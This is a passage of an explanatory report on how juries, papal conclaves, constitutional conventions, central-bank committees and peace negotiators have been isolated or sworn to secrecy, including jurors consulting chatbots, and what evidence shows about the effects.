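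An American court applying the presumption of prejudice might have reached a different result, since the government would have had to show that the unexamined devices did not matter. In this case, the convictions stood because the evidence was missing. The research would probably also have gone undiscovered if the jury had been unanimous, since the only juror who reported it was the one who disagreed with the verdict.

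### When a court declines to look

A Massachusetts judge refused to begin an inquiry of this kind after the trial of Lindsay Clancy, who was charged with murdering her three young children. The judge declared a mistrial on 4 September 2026 because the jurors could not agree. Eleven thought that mental illness meant she was not criminally responsible, and one wanted to convict. Casey (2026), in *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*, reports that her lawyer then asked the court to question that juror about his alleged phone use during deliberations, which Massachusetts forbids, and to obtain his call and text records.

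On 21 October Judge William Sullivan denied the request. According to WRGA's *Lindsay Clancy holdout juror won't have to turn over phone* (2026), he reasoned that the defence had raised the matter only after the mistrial, and that information emerging later could not be used to challenge the decision to declare it. He also wrote that the court must not probe a juror's thinking or disagreements among jurors. The juror has said that he and the others used their phones only during breaks, and nobody has shown otherwise.

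*Hicks* and *Clancy* raised different legal questions, as one concerned convictions and the other a jury that never reached a verdict. There was also much less evidence in *Clancy*, where the phone use was only alleged. But Sullivan's good reason for caution applies to both. If losing parties could search the phone of any juror they suspected, a lone dissenter would have to worry about the consequences of holding out. Courts protect jurors from that pressure partly by accepting that they will miss some breaches.

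### When the juror asks a chatbot

In June 2026 a judge in Georgia halted jury selection in the murder trial of Lacy Boles. Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026) reports that a prospective juror had asked the chatbot about the case and shared its answer with others waiting to be questioned. The court clerk found out and told the judge, who held the prospective juror in contempt, sent the whole group home and rescheduled the trial for November.

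The judge could start again because he learned of the breach before the trial began, but one person's question had spoiled an entire pool of jurors in a day. The CPS, the public prosecutor for England and Wales, advises that the English offence under section 20A applies from the moment a juror is sworn in, so it would not have covered someone still waiting for selection.

After that moment the English wording fits chatbots well, since a juror who types a prompt is plainly "asking a question". The notice jurors receive is less clear. The 2018 version of *Your Legal Responsibilities as a Juror* bans looking for information on the internet "or anywhere else" and gives Facebook and Twitter as examples of places not to discuss the case, but it does not mention AI. A juror who asks a chatbot to explain "intent" might not think of that as looking up the case, although the notice does forbid researching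 legal terms. In New Zealand, where judges' instructions already name Google, The Listener carried a warning that generative AI poses a new threat to fair trials. National Law Review advises American lawyers to request instructions that ban generative AI by name, and to ask prospective jurors how they use it, which suggests that not every judge already gives such instructions.

A chatbot may also mislead a juror more easily than a search engine would. National Law Review gives the example of a juror who wants to know the legal standard for negligence. A search might lead to a Wikipedia article, which the juror would probably recognise as informal. A chatbot can give a confident, legal-sounding answer with citations that ignores which state's law applies or includes an invented rule. The article offers no evidence that jurors trust Wikipedia less, but it is right that a false statement of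 the law is more dangerous when it looks like a judge's direction.

The larger difference is that a search engine mostly finds what other people have written, while a chatbot can discuss the evidence. A juror could describe the testimony and ask whether the defendant sounds guilty. That would be like talking the case over with a friend, and it would break the ban on outside discussion as well as the ban on research. Jurors have sought outside advice before, and the Law Commission mentions an English jury that consulted a ouija board. But a chatbot is available to anyone with a phone, and it gives reasons that a juror can repeat as her own.

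It is less clear whether chatbots make breaches harder to investigate. In *Hicks* the court could list every page Juror 5 had opened and judge how harmful each one was. A chatbot's answers vary, so investigators cannot reconstruct one by asking the same question again. But a conversation still saved in the juror's account is a better record than a browsing history, because it shows exactly what the juror asked and read. Either way, somebody must first suspect that there was a conversation. According to National Law Review, there were no known reports of a civil verdict being overturned because a juror had used AI, which it took as a sign that such use was going undetected rather than absent.

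A group that deliberated under a ban on AI but went home at night would have the same problem, and probably a worse one. Jurors swear an oath, risk prison and need only avoid information about one case. Members of a citizens' panel on values would have to avoid a tool that many of them use every day for other things, and almost any conversation with it might touch on what the panel is discussing.

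### What might improve compliance

Taking away phones is the most direct remedy. In 2012 the Law Commission found that some English courts took jurors' devices for the whole day and others only during deliberations, while some had apparently let jurors keep them in the jury room, against official guidance. *The Criminal Procedure Rules* now include a rule on surrendering devices. This should prevent jurors from checking facts during deliberations, but it would not have stopped Juror 5, who did his research at home after a day in court. To prevent that, courts would have to go back to sequestering juries.

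Judges have also relied on punishment. After the Dallas case the Lord Chief Justice said that prison was "virtually inevitable" for jurors who misused the internet, and two more jurors later received two months each, one for research and the other for posting his views of the case on Facebook. Nobody seems to have measured whether these sentences deter others. Juror 5 searched despite knowing the rule and the penalty, but we can't tell from one case how many other jurors the threat restrained. Harsh penalties may also discourage reporting, since jurors may be reluctant to expose a colleague to prison over a few minutes on Google. Under the practice direction quoted by the Law Commission, judges should encourage jurors to raise concerns but avoid threatening them with contempt.

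Courts could explain the rule better at almost no cost. The model direction for English judges gives a good explanation, which is that private research is unfair because neither side would know about it or be able to respond. The written notice that jurors keep is vaguer. Its section "Why Do I Need to Follow These Rules?" mentions fairness but mostly warns that a breach may stop the trial and waste time and taxpayers' money. A juror who believes that his search will stay secret, or that the verdict is already settled, could conclude that none of this applies to him. The juror who said that the research no longer mattered seems to have reasoned roughly this way. But the Court of Appeal found that Juror 5 understood the reason for the rule, so a better explanation would probably help jurors who are confused about the rule more than those who are curious about the case. The Law Commission knew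 of no evidence for some lawyers' worry that warning jurors about the internet gives them the idea of using it.

Thomas's 2013 survey gives courts good reason to answer jurors' questions. In it, 49% of jurors wanted more guidance on what to do if they were confused about a legal issue, and looking up legal terms was by far the most common kind of research they admitted. Every juror who had received written directions on the law found them helpful, and 85% of the others said they would have found them helpful. English judges now often give juries written questions that lead them through the law to a verdict, and they can explain a point of law before the jury hears the relevant evidence. In *Hicks* the jurors sent a note asking what "intent" meant, and the judge discussed with the lawyers how to answer it, so both sides knew about the question, as the two reasons for the rule require.

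No one has tested whether juries that get more answers do less research. The approach is also limited because a judge can define "intent" but cannot tell jurors what sentence a co-defendant received. Juror 5 seems to have wanted to know what had happened to Rory Wilson, and the only proper answer was that the jury should not consider it.

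## How was the papal conclave sealed, and does the seal hold?

The Catholic Church still keeps its papal electors under guard until they finish, a practice courts have largely given up. When a pope dies or resigns, the cardinals under 80 vote in the Sistine Chapel until two-thirds of them agree on a successor, and they have no phones, post or news until then. The word "conclave" comes from the Latin for "with a key". The people who first locked the cardinals in mostly wanted them to hurry, but the isolation also protected them from outside influence.

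### Viterbo, 1268 to 1271

Pope Clement IV died on 29 November 1268 in Viterbo, a town north of Rome. By custom the cardinals met there to elect his successor, but they could not agree. Some supported Charles of Anjou, a French prince who had recently become king of Sicily and was extending his power over Italy. Others, mostly Italians, had enough votes to deny a French candidate the necessary two-thirds. The vacancy lasted 1,006 days, the longest in the Church's history, and three cardinals died before it ended.

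According to the Associated Press, the townspeople's rage ended the Viterbo election. In the familiar story, they locked the cardinals in the bishop's palace, cut their food to bread and water and took off the roof. *Sede Vacante*, a history by John Paul Adams of California State University, Northridge, checks the story against the surviving documents.

The officials of Viterbo certainly locked the cardinals in, since the cardinals excommunicated them for it in June 1270. The cardinals complained that two sick colleagues could not leave for better lodgings. The palace also had no latrine, and people insulted and harassed the cardinals on the way to one outside. It is less clear when the confinement began. The cardinals had excommunicated an earlier official by January 1270, but the Latin verb they used could mean that he had confined them or that he had harassed them.

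There is also good evidence that at least part of the building had no roof. On 8 June 1270 the cardinals asked the town's officials to let out the Bishop of Ostia, who was ill, and they dated their letter from the "uncovered palace" (*in Palatio discooperto*). The letter doesn't show who removed the roof or why, and since building had begun only in 1266, the roof may have been unfinished. An English cardinal supposedly joked that the roof had to come off to let the Holy Spirit in, but that story comes from Onofrio Panvinio, a historian who wrote some three centuries later. The evidence for the bread and water is weaker still, because that detail appears in later accounts and the complaints that CSUN quotes do not mention food.

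The cardinals remained in contact with outsiders while they were locked in. They wrote letters and received envoys from the King of France. In October 1270 one of them, still in the palace, admitted nuns to a convent he had founded. A son of Raniero Gatto, the town captain who had locked the cardinals in, was present. In March 1271 Charles and the new French king, Philip III, came to Viterbo to press for a decision.

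The decision came on 1 September 1271, about fifteen months after the cardinals' protest. The cardinals had handed the choice to a committee of six, in which five members could elect the sixth, or all six could agree on somebody else. The committee was given two days but took only one to choose Teobaldo Visconti, an archdeacon, not a cardinal, who was away on crusade in Palestine. He became Pope Gregory X. Confinement may have worn the cardinals down, but only slowly. Pressure from the kings and the switch to a committee are at least as likely to have ended the deadlock.

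### The rules of 1274

In 1274, at the Second Council of Lyons, Gregory made locking-in compulsory with a law known as *Ubi periculum*. He justified it by the damage that long vacancies had done to the Church. The Second Council of Lyons' *Constitutions* set out the procedure:

- For ten days after the pope's death, the cardinals present wait for absent colleagues.
- They then move into the palace where he lived, each with one servant, or two if he clearly needs them. They live together in one locked room with no partitions or curtains.
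- Nobody may send them a message or speak to one of them secretly. Anyone who does is automatically excommunicated, which means excluded from the sacraments from the moment of the offence, without a trial. Visitors may enter only on election business, and only if all the cardinals present agree.
- Food comes through a window that nobody can climb through. After three days without a result, the cardinals get a single dish at each of their two daily meals.
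- After five more days they get only bread, wine and water.

The cardinals also received no income from the papal treasury during the election and could attend to other business only in an emergency. Gregory left enforcement to the rulers of the city where the election took place. They had to swear publicly to apply the rules without adding restrictions of their own. If they cheated, they lost their offices and any land they held from the Church, and their city lost its bishopric.

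The ban on messages keeps outside influence away from the cardinals. Hunger and lost income only put pressure on them to agree, as hunger once did on English juries. Gregory also urged the cardinals to set aside bargains and promises, because a vote given under a pledge is not free.

The law shortened papal elections immediately. *Papal elections and conclaves of the 13th Century*, from the online catalogue The Cardinals of the Holy Roman Church, records that the first conclave under it, in January 1276, lasted one day and the second, that July, lasted nine. The cardinals found the second so harsh that they asked the new pope, Adrian V, to abolish the practice. He suspended the law the day after his election, intending to publish a milder version, but died five weeks later without doing so. His successor, John XXI, formally revoked it. In 1294 Celestine V, whose own election had followed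 a vacancy of more than two years, brought the conclave back. The next pope, Boniface VIII, added Gregory's law to the Church's permanent legal code.

| Vacancy | Gregory's rules | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1268–71 | Not yet made | 33 months |
| January 1276 | In force | Three weeks at most |
| June–July 1276 | In force | 19 days |
| August–September 1276 | Suspended | 21 days |
| 1277 | Revoked | 6 months |
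| 1280–81 | Revoked | 6 months |
| 1285 | Revoked | 5 days |
| 1287–88 | Revoked | 11 months |
| 1292–94 | Revoked | 27 months |
| December 1294 | Restored | 11 days |

All three vacancies under the rules were short, while four of the six after their suspension lasted six months or more. Three cases are weak evidence that the rules sped up elections, however, and cardinals could be quick without them. They filled the vacancy of 1216 in two days and that of 1254 in five. The first vacancy after the suspension lasted only two days longer than the one before it.

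Conditions other than confinement changed too. By 1277 only seven electors were left, so any three of them could block a result. In December 1294 the cardinals did not have to wait for news of a pope's death, because Celestine had resigned. An earlier attempt at confinement went badly in 1241, when a Roman senator locked the cardinals up. They still took about two months from the death of one pope to elect the next. One cardinal died during the vacancy, the new pope died sixteen days after his election, and the next vacancy lasted more than nineteen months.

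The rules probably sped up papal elections, if only because the cardinals were so anxious to be rid of them. It is much harder to say whether the rules improved the choice of pope, and the length of a vacancy doesn't show that.

### How kings still got in

Gregory's rules relied on guards who could have their own interest in the result. At Viterbo in 1270, both officials who confined the cardinals were followers of Charles of Anjou. During the election of 1280–81, when the rules were not in force, the town's magistrates forcibly removed two Orsini cardinals, accusing them of obstructing the election. The remaining cardinals elected Simon de Brion, a Frenchman whom Charles supported.

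From the seventeenth century, the Catholic rulers of France, Spain and Austria claimed the right to veto a candidate. A friendly cardinal could learn of the veto before entering the conclave and announce it inside, so nobody had to smuggle a message past the guards. In 1903 Cardinal Jan Puzyna, the Bishop of Kraków, announced that Emperor Franz Joseph of Austria objected to Mariano Rampolla, one of the leading candidates. The cardinals elected Giuseppe Sarto instead, though Rampolla might have lost anyway. This was the last time a monarch used the veto, and Sarto, as Pius X, banned it the following year.

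*Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996), the constitution that governs papal elections today, still forbids cardinals and conclave staff to pass on a government's veto, "even under the guise of a simple desire", on pain of automatic excommunication. It extends the prohibition to every attempt by outsiders to influence the election, and the cardinals swear in the chapel never to support such an attempt.

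This rule applies to the cardinal carrying the message, because walls can't stop him from arriving with instructions. It depends on his conscience, and an outsider couldn't tell whether he was passing on a government's wishes or happened to share them.

### The present rules

John Paul II kept the locked doors but ended the harsh living conditions. The cardinals now sleep in the Domus Sanctae Marthae, a guesthouse inside the Vatican, and travel to the Sistine Chapel to vote. This is more comfortable than sharing one room without curtains, but it gives the guards a larger area to secure. Nobody may approach the cardinals while they travel, and anyone who meets one by chance may not talk to him.

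During the election the cardinals may not write to or telephone anyone outside, read newspapers, listen to the radio or watch television. They have to settle their business beforehand. Exceptions need the approval of a committee of the camerlengo (the cardinal in charge of administration while there is no pope) and three cardinals drawn by lot. Nobody may bring in a device that can record or transmit sound, pictures or writing, and technicians search the chapel for hidden equipment.

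A conclave also needs cooks, cleaners, doctors, and priests to hear confessions. The camerlengo and his three assistants approve these staff in advance, and the staff swear perpetual secrecy. John Paul II threatened staff who broke secrecy with automatic excommunication, but the oath he had them sign left the penalty to the next pope. In *Normas Nonnullas*, Benedict XVI (2013) wrote automatic excommunication into the oath and applied the same penalty to anyone who planted recording equipment.

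The cardinals swear secrecy twice, once in the meetings before the conclave and again in the chapel. They disguise their handwriting on the ballots, and officials burn the ballots together with any notes of the count. The clauses on cardinals' secrecy place a grave burden on the cardinal's conscience but specify no automatic penalty. A cardinal who gives a vote count to a journalist is therefore apparently not excommunicated automatically, although a cook who repeats an overheard count is. Cardinals do incur automatic excommunication for buying or selling votes and for making binding pacts about them.

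A papal election would stand even if it had been bought. John Paul II declared elections void if they departed from the prescribed procedure, but he made an exception for simony, the buying and selling of Church office, so that nobody could use it to challenge a pope's legitimacy. Courts, by contrast, sometimes overturn a verdict because of what a juror did. An institution that can't risk reopening its decisions has to rely more on preventing misconduct.

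### May 2025

The latest conclave, which elected Pope Leo XIV, had 133 electors from 70 countries, although John Paul II's constitution set a maximum of 120. They surrendered their phones and other devices on the way in. The Vatican switched off the mobile signal throughout its territory, and the chapel reportedly had jamming equipment. The cardinals first voted on the evening of 7 May and chose Robert Prevost, an American, on the fourth ballot the next afternoon.

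At least one phone got into the Sistine Chapel despite the precautions. *Cardinal found with phone during secret conclave to elect Pope Leo* (McElwee, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the incident, drawing on *The Election of Pope Leo XIV*, a book by the Vatican correspondents Gerard O'Connell and Elisabetta Piqué. As the cardinals prepared for the first ballot, security staff detected an active mobile connection in the chapel. An older cardinal found a phone in his pocket and handed it over. The book does not name him or suggest that he meant to keep it. In Rome Reports' *Inside the Sistine Chapel during the conclave*, Piqué says that someone had to knock on the chapel door to warn the cardinals.

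The Vatican press office did not respond to Reuters about the book, so the story, though detailed and plausible, rests on the book's sources. Nobody seems to have checked the cardinal's pockets when devices were handed over, which suggests that this first step relied on trust, but the detectors found the phone before anyone had voted. Neither account explains how the phone could have had an active connection in a room fitted with jammers, so it is uncertain whether a message could have got through. Jamming does not affect software that runs on the phone itself, which can now include an AI model.

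### Secrets get out more easily than messages get in

The seal has repeatedly failed to keep the proceedings secret. In 2005 the Italian journalist Lucio Brunelli published what he described as a cardinal's diary of the election of Benedict XVI, with vote totals. O'Connell reconstructed the 2013 election of Pope Francis in a 2019 book. He and Piqué had the results of each 2025 ballot within months of the election. By their account, Prevost received between 20 and 30 votes in the first round and 108 in the last, when he needed 89.

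These accounts come from people recalling a secret event, and the details do not always match. The National Catholic Reporter, citing the book, says the Hungarian cardinal Péter Erdő led the first ballot, while McElwee presents Prevost and the Italian Pietro Parolin as the two immediate front-runners. A cardinal also accidentally cast two ballots, and everyone had to vote again. The National Catholic Reporter places this in the decisive round, but Rome Reports says it delayed the first black smoke, the signal of an unsuccessful vote, by two hours.

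Cardinals do talk, however, and there is little sign that anyone punishes them. In November 2025, O'Connell and Piqué handed Pope Leo a Spanish edition of their book on a flight to Ankara. Only he could have authorised the disclosures, and neither account reports that he had.

There is much less evidence of outside influence on the cardinals. Apart from the phone, no account of the 2025 voting describes a message reaching a cardinal. That absence is some evidence that none did, because the sources shared even trivial details, such as who had offered Prevost a cough drop and that several cardinals had overslept after surrendering the phones they used as alarm clocks. Somebody would probably have mentioned an outside message if it had circulated in the guesthouse, but a message that one cardinal received and kept to himself would have gone unreported.

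Isolation was easier to maintain than secrecy because it had to last only about a day, while secrecy has to last forever. A cardinal may find it easy to go without a newspaper for that long, but much harder to refuse to talk to a friendly journalist three years later.

Leaks may eventually influence the voting too. A cardinal who expects the vote totals to appear in a book might hesitate to be one of the few voting for an embarrassing candidate. So far the published figures have mostly been totals, which protects individual voters. But in a smaller group, or one whose members had publicly declared their views, readers could work out from the totals who had voted for whom.

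Isolation also leaves the cardinals open to influence from one another. The cardinals who read out the ballots are chosen by lot, and Erdő was drawn for the first vote. According to the National Catholic Reporter, his voice weakened as he read 133 names, and cardinals later remarked that he "looked very old". Prevost was drawn the next morning and read steadily through two ballots. Erdő's support fell and Prevost's rose. The cardinals gave this explanation after they knew the result, so it may not be true. If it is, the draw for a clerical task helped choose the pope, and jamming equipment could not have prevented that. Munsterman had a similar suspicion about sequestered jurors.

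### Why the Church can enforce the rules

The Church can isolate a conclave more easily than almost any court can sequester a jury. It has to supervise fewer than 150 people in one chapel and one guesthouse, usually for a few days once in a decade or so, whereas New York had to put up jury after jury in hotels. The Vatican is also a sovereign state and, unlike a judge, can close its own streets and switch off its own phone masts.

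The electors also cooperate. They are celibate, so none leaves a spouse alone with small children, and they have spent most of their lives obeying the institution that wrote the rules. Each swears an oath with his hand on the Gospels. When he votes, he calls on Christ, "who will be my judge", to witness that he has chosen the man he thinks should be elected. Excommunication is a serious threat to a person who believes in it, but it would mean nothing to most members of a citizens' panel, and organisers could hardly threaten volunteers with prison instead.

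Shared belief does not always prevent leaks. The cardinals who described the ballots to O'Connell and Piqué had taken the same oath as everyone else. Belief seems to work best when people have to obey only briefly and others would notice a breach.

### The open weeks beforehand

A conclave begins between 15 and 20 days after the papacy falls vacant, or sooner if all the electors have arrived. Until then the cardinals hold daily meetings called general congregations. Those over 80 may attend but cannot vote in the election. The cardinals arrange the funeral, discuss the problems facing the Church, and hear one another speak. The college is drawn from 70 countries, and without these meetings many members would barely know the people they are choosing between.

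The cardinals swear secrecy at these meetings but are not isolated. After each session they can read the papers, call home and dine with whomever they like. John Paul II explicitly allowed them to exchange views on the election during the vacancy, provided they made no binding promises. He urged them to resist pressure groups and "the suggestions of the mass media", but he did not forbid them from following the news.

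In 2025 the cardinals had plenty to read about the candidates. The *College of Cardinals Report*, a website by two Catholic journalists, profiled possible popes, and SNAP, an American network of abuse survivors, publicised how individual cardinals had dealt with abuse cases. Piqué herself reported that Francis had not wanted Parolin to succeed him. By her account, the article circulated among Latin American cardinals who had believed the opposite, and they began to consider somebody else. O'Connell's sources told him that the Filipino cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle had lost many supporters because of a video of him singing John Lennon's "Imagine". Journalists may overestimate the influence of journalism, especially their own, but the claim about Parolin is specific. Some cardinals had also expected him to enter the conclave with 40 to 45 votes, and he received fewer than 30 in the first ballot.

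Francis died on 21 April, so the cardinals had sixteen days of open conversation and publicity before roughly one day of isolation, which is an extreme form of final-phase isolation. On the morning of 7 May, a cardinal could have asked a chatbot to compare the candidates without breaking any isolation rule, although he would not have been allowed to tell it what his colleagues had said in the meetings.

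The sealed period is also mainly for voting. After an inconclusive first evening, the cardinals vote up to four times a day, and the rules provide a pause for discussion only after three more days without a result. The 2025 conclave ended long before that point. The cardinals could talk at meals and in the guesthouse, but they had held their organised debates earlier, in the general congregations, when they still had their phones.

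## What do closed doors do for people drafting a constitution or a policy?

A conclave combines isolation with secrecy. The men who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 kept their debates secret for almost four months, but they met in the middle of Philadelphia and could read, write and dine as they pleased. Most closed drafting sessions work the same way, so they are good evidence about the effects of secrecy but not of isolation.

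### Philadelphia, 1787

Virginia's delegates finished the plan that set the agenda for the Federal Convention of 1787 before the Convention had a secrecy rule. *Farrand on the Federal Convention of 1787* (Farrand, 1911) reports that delegates from several states gathered on 14 May, the date Congress had set, but business could not begin until the 25th. The Virginians used the delay to prepare their plan for a national government, which they presented on 29 May. Sentries guarded the doors, and under a rule adopted that same day, nobody could print, publish or communicate anything said in the room without the Convention's permission.

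Outside the room, the delegates lived much like other visitors to the city. Many lodged in taverns and boarding houses, and George Washington, who presided, stayed with the merchant Robert Morris and went fishing during a recess. Farrand's *The Records of the Federal Convention of 1787, vol. 3* collects letters from those months along with Washington's diary. The secrecy rule held well, partly because of Washington's authority. William Pierce, a delegate from Georgia, recalled that when somebody dropped a copy of the proposals, Washington scolded the whole room, threw the paper on the table and invited its owner to collect it, but nobody did.

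The rule did limit the outside advice delegates could get. Luther Martin of Maryland, who left early and opposed the Constitution, complained that he had wanted to consult able people in other states but was not free to tell them what the Convention was discussing. He could still seek general advice, just as a delegate under the same rule today could ask a chatbot how a country should choose its senate.

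James Madison, a Virginia delegate, gave the best-known defence of the secrecy rule. He argued that the delegates' opinions were at first so varied and crude that they needed long debate and a willingness to give way. Delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to stay consistent, but in private they could drop an opinion once they stopped believing it. Madison thought the Convention would never have adopted a constitution if its debates had been public.

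The historian Jared Sparks wrote these words in his journal in April 1830, summarising in the third person what Madison had told him, but people often quote them as Madison's own. Madison was then 79 and was describing events from 43 years earlier. He also gave Sparks an example of how badly participants could remember the Convention. Alexander Hamilton had denied favouring a president for life and had cited his own written plan as proof, but the plan kept the president in office "during good behavior".

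Madison made this argument in old age, but other delegates had made similar ones in 1787. That May, George Mason of Virginia wrote to his son that closed doors would protect half-formed proposals from public misunderstanding. According to Madison's notes for 28 May, Mason and Rufus King of Massachusetts opposed a rule that would have let members call for individual votes to be recorded, because members would change their minds and a record would make that harder. The Convention dropped the rule. This is good evidence that delegates wanted privacy so that they could change their minds. Madison, who was proud of the Constitution, was only guessing when he claimed that a public convention would have failed.

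### A public assembly in France

Two years later the French National Constituent Assembly, with about 1,200 deputies, began to write a constitution in front of spectators, who cheered and heckled from the galleries. When the deputies debated whether the king should have an absolute veto, lists of those in favour circulated in Paris, and some of these deputies received threats.

The political theorist Jon Elster (2000) compared the two bodies in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*. He uses "arguing" to mean offering reasons that anyone might accept, and "bargaining" to mean relying on threats and promises.

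Delegates at Philadelphia bargained frankly. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states might find a foreign ally if the large ones pressed them too hard. In August, delegates from New England and the Deep South reached what Madison's notes call an "understanding". Congress could regulate shipping by a simple majority but could not ban the slave trade before 1808. The people enslaved through that trade had no representatives at the convention.

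Such offers are embarrassing to make in front of an audience. *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes*, by Damele, quotes Elster's view that even purely selfish speakers may have to "substitute the language of impartial argument for the language of self-interest". Elster calls this the civilizing effect of hypocrisy. In *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, he argues that publicity can limit opportunism to some extent, because people have to behave consistently with the principles they profess. But he also thinks that publicity can give passion more influence, as the threats in Paris suggest.

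The two assemblies differed in more than whether they met in public. The Philadelphia convention had 55 delegates and a single task. The French deputies were also governing a country in revolution, and Elster stresses how often other business interrupted their work on the constitution. The French constitution of 1791 lasted less than a year and the American one is still in force, but nobody can say how much of that difference is due to the public watching the French debates.

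### Does an audience improve an argument?

Elster recommended combining private committees with public full sessions, because he expected total secrecy to encourage deals between interests and total publicity to encourage grandstanding. Elster (2015) notes that vote trading can survive when the drafters will go on working together as legislators, since anyone who breaks a bargain can expect retaliation. Drafters who disband afterwards are less able to punish a broken bargain.

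Simone Chambers, also a political theorist, is less confident that an audience produces principled argument. In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004) she accepts that people who deliberate in private may fall back on reasons that satisfy only the interests represented in the room. But speakers facing a mass audience can resort to flattery and slogans. She wants reasons to survive close questioning and to address everyone affected, and she thinks closed groups are often better at the questioning.

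In *Polarization and Publicity* (2007), the political scientist David Stasavage models representatives who know something their constituents don't and who also want to look loyal. In public, if they care enough about looking loyal, they repeat what their constituents already believe, so the constituents learn nothing from them. Behind closed doors they can say what they know, but constituents then find it harder to tell whether they are loyal.

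Elster and Stasavage disagree mainly about what audiences reward. In Elster's account, speakers have to sound impartial, which is plausible if listeners come from many groups and dislike open selfishness, while in Stasavage's they have to sound loyal, which is plausible if each speaker answers to one group. Someone chosen by lot for a panel on the values of AI would probably feel less pressure to sound loyal than someone sent by a trade union or a church.

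### What happened when the Federal Reserve's members learned about the transcripts

The best measurements come from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time, usually meet eight times a year. Since the 1970s its staff had taped the meetings to help them write minutes. Members believed, correctly, that the staff then erased the tapes, but most didn't learn until October 1993 that the staff had first typed out nearly everything and kept a copy. Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open at the time. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

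Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew that the public would read it. Meade and Stasavage did so in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). For meetings from 1989 to 1997, they coded whether members disagreed aloud with the interest rate that Greenspan proposed at the start of each policy discussion. Members became less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, but their votes, which the Fed had always published, did not change. This supports the idea that publishing the transcripts caused the change in what people said.

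Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, worried that a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the economy and the way economists talked about it were changing too. They tested for two effects. Members who expect readers might prepare harder, which is the discipline effect, or avoid standing out, which is the conformity effect. Both should be strongest among newcomers, whose reputations are least settled, so the researchers compared newcomers with veterans. Their equation is:

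y = α + δ + ηE + φ(T × E)

Here y is a measure of how a member spoke at a meeting, such as the number of questions asked. α stands for the member's usual habits, and δ for anything that affected everyone at the meeting, such as a recession. E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, η is the ordinary effect of experience, and T is 0 before the revelation and 1 after it. The key term is φ, which measures how differently publication affected newcomers and veterans. For the count of numbers quoted in discussions of the economy, φ was −0.21. For a newcomer and a veteran 20 years apart in experience, this means the newcomer's count rose by 4.2 more per meeting than the veteran's, or about half the earlier average.

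The main sample consisted of the 19 members serving in October 1993, and covered the four years before and after that date. The researchers also used software to sort the members' words into 40 topics. For each meeting, they analysed the round of largely prepared statements on the economy separately from the policy discussion, in which members had to react to Greenspan's proposal.

| Change among newcomers, relative to veterans with 20 more years' experience | Statements on the economy | Policy discussion |
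|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Separate statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more for meetings and then taken less part in the debate. To weigh these effects against each other, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence. A member scored highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up her topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including over what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting. The researchers concluded that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, but they did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. Their measure can't show whether decisions improved, since colleagues might take up a topic because it is safe to discuss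 on the record rather than because it is important.

The evidence for conformity is also mixed. Meade and Stasavage found that spoken dissent fell on average. Hansen and colleagues, using their own measure, found no clear average fall, only a change among newcomers relative to veterans. When they applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's coding, even that difference was not statistically significant. The change in style is clearer. In policy discussions, the average member used 30% more words but asked 29% fewer questions, although the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections.

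Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, estimated how often members recommended the right policy by fitting a model of the committee to records from 1970 to 2008. Publication reduced dissent on average but made correct recommendations more likely overall, with better results in recessions and worse ones in booms. The overall improvement came mainly from members suppressing their own policy leanings to look competent and unbiased, which is very close to Elster's civilizing hypocrisy. The estimate depends on the model's account of which policy was right, but it undermines the assumption that less dissent must mean worse decisions.

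Publication can also lead members to hold the real argument outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to tell them which way he was leaning. Calomiris (2020) thinks that members negotiate away embarrassing disagreements in advance, and points out that governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013. But such private talks do not explain the results of Hansen and colleagues, which became stronger when they left out every governor except Greenspan.

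The Bank of England's rate-setters now argue freely on the first day of a meeting, with the recorder off. On the second day they read out prepared explanations, and the Bank publishes that transcript after eight years. Kevin Warsh, whose review led to this arrangement, became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2026. Reuters' *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026) reports that he favours something similar for the Fed, while the political scientist Sarah Binder warns that suspicions would grow as soon as people heard that the recorder was off. In June Warsh appointed a task force on the Fed's communications, according to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026). A former official has instead called for the Fed to publish its transcripts sooner, according to Koroes's *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*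 (2026).

### Thirteen days at Camp David

FOMC members could read the news and talk to outsiders between meetings throughout this period. Peace negotiators have sometimes tried isolation as well as secrecy. In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter took Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, and kept the press out for thirteen days. In his memoir *Keeping Faith* (1982), Carter wrote that he wanted to avoid posturing and public statements that would freeze the two sides' positions. Madison gave much the same reason for closing the doors at Philadelphia.

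Carter had also hoped that living close together would help the two leaders understand each other, but it didn't. After three days of quarrels he kept them mostly apart, and the Americans carried drafts between the cabins. Confinement did make it harder to walk out. When Sadat prepared to leave on the eleventh day, Carter went to his cabin and talked him out of it.

The delegations still had telephones, and a call from outside, which complete isolation would have prevented, helped to save the talks. Begin was refusing to remove Israeli settlements from the Sinai peninsula. Avraham Tamir, a general in his delegation, arranged for Ariel Sharon, a minister who had championed settlements, to call Begin. Sharon said he saw no military objection to giving up the settlements, and Begin agreed to let the Israeli parliament decide.

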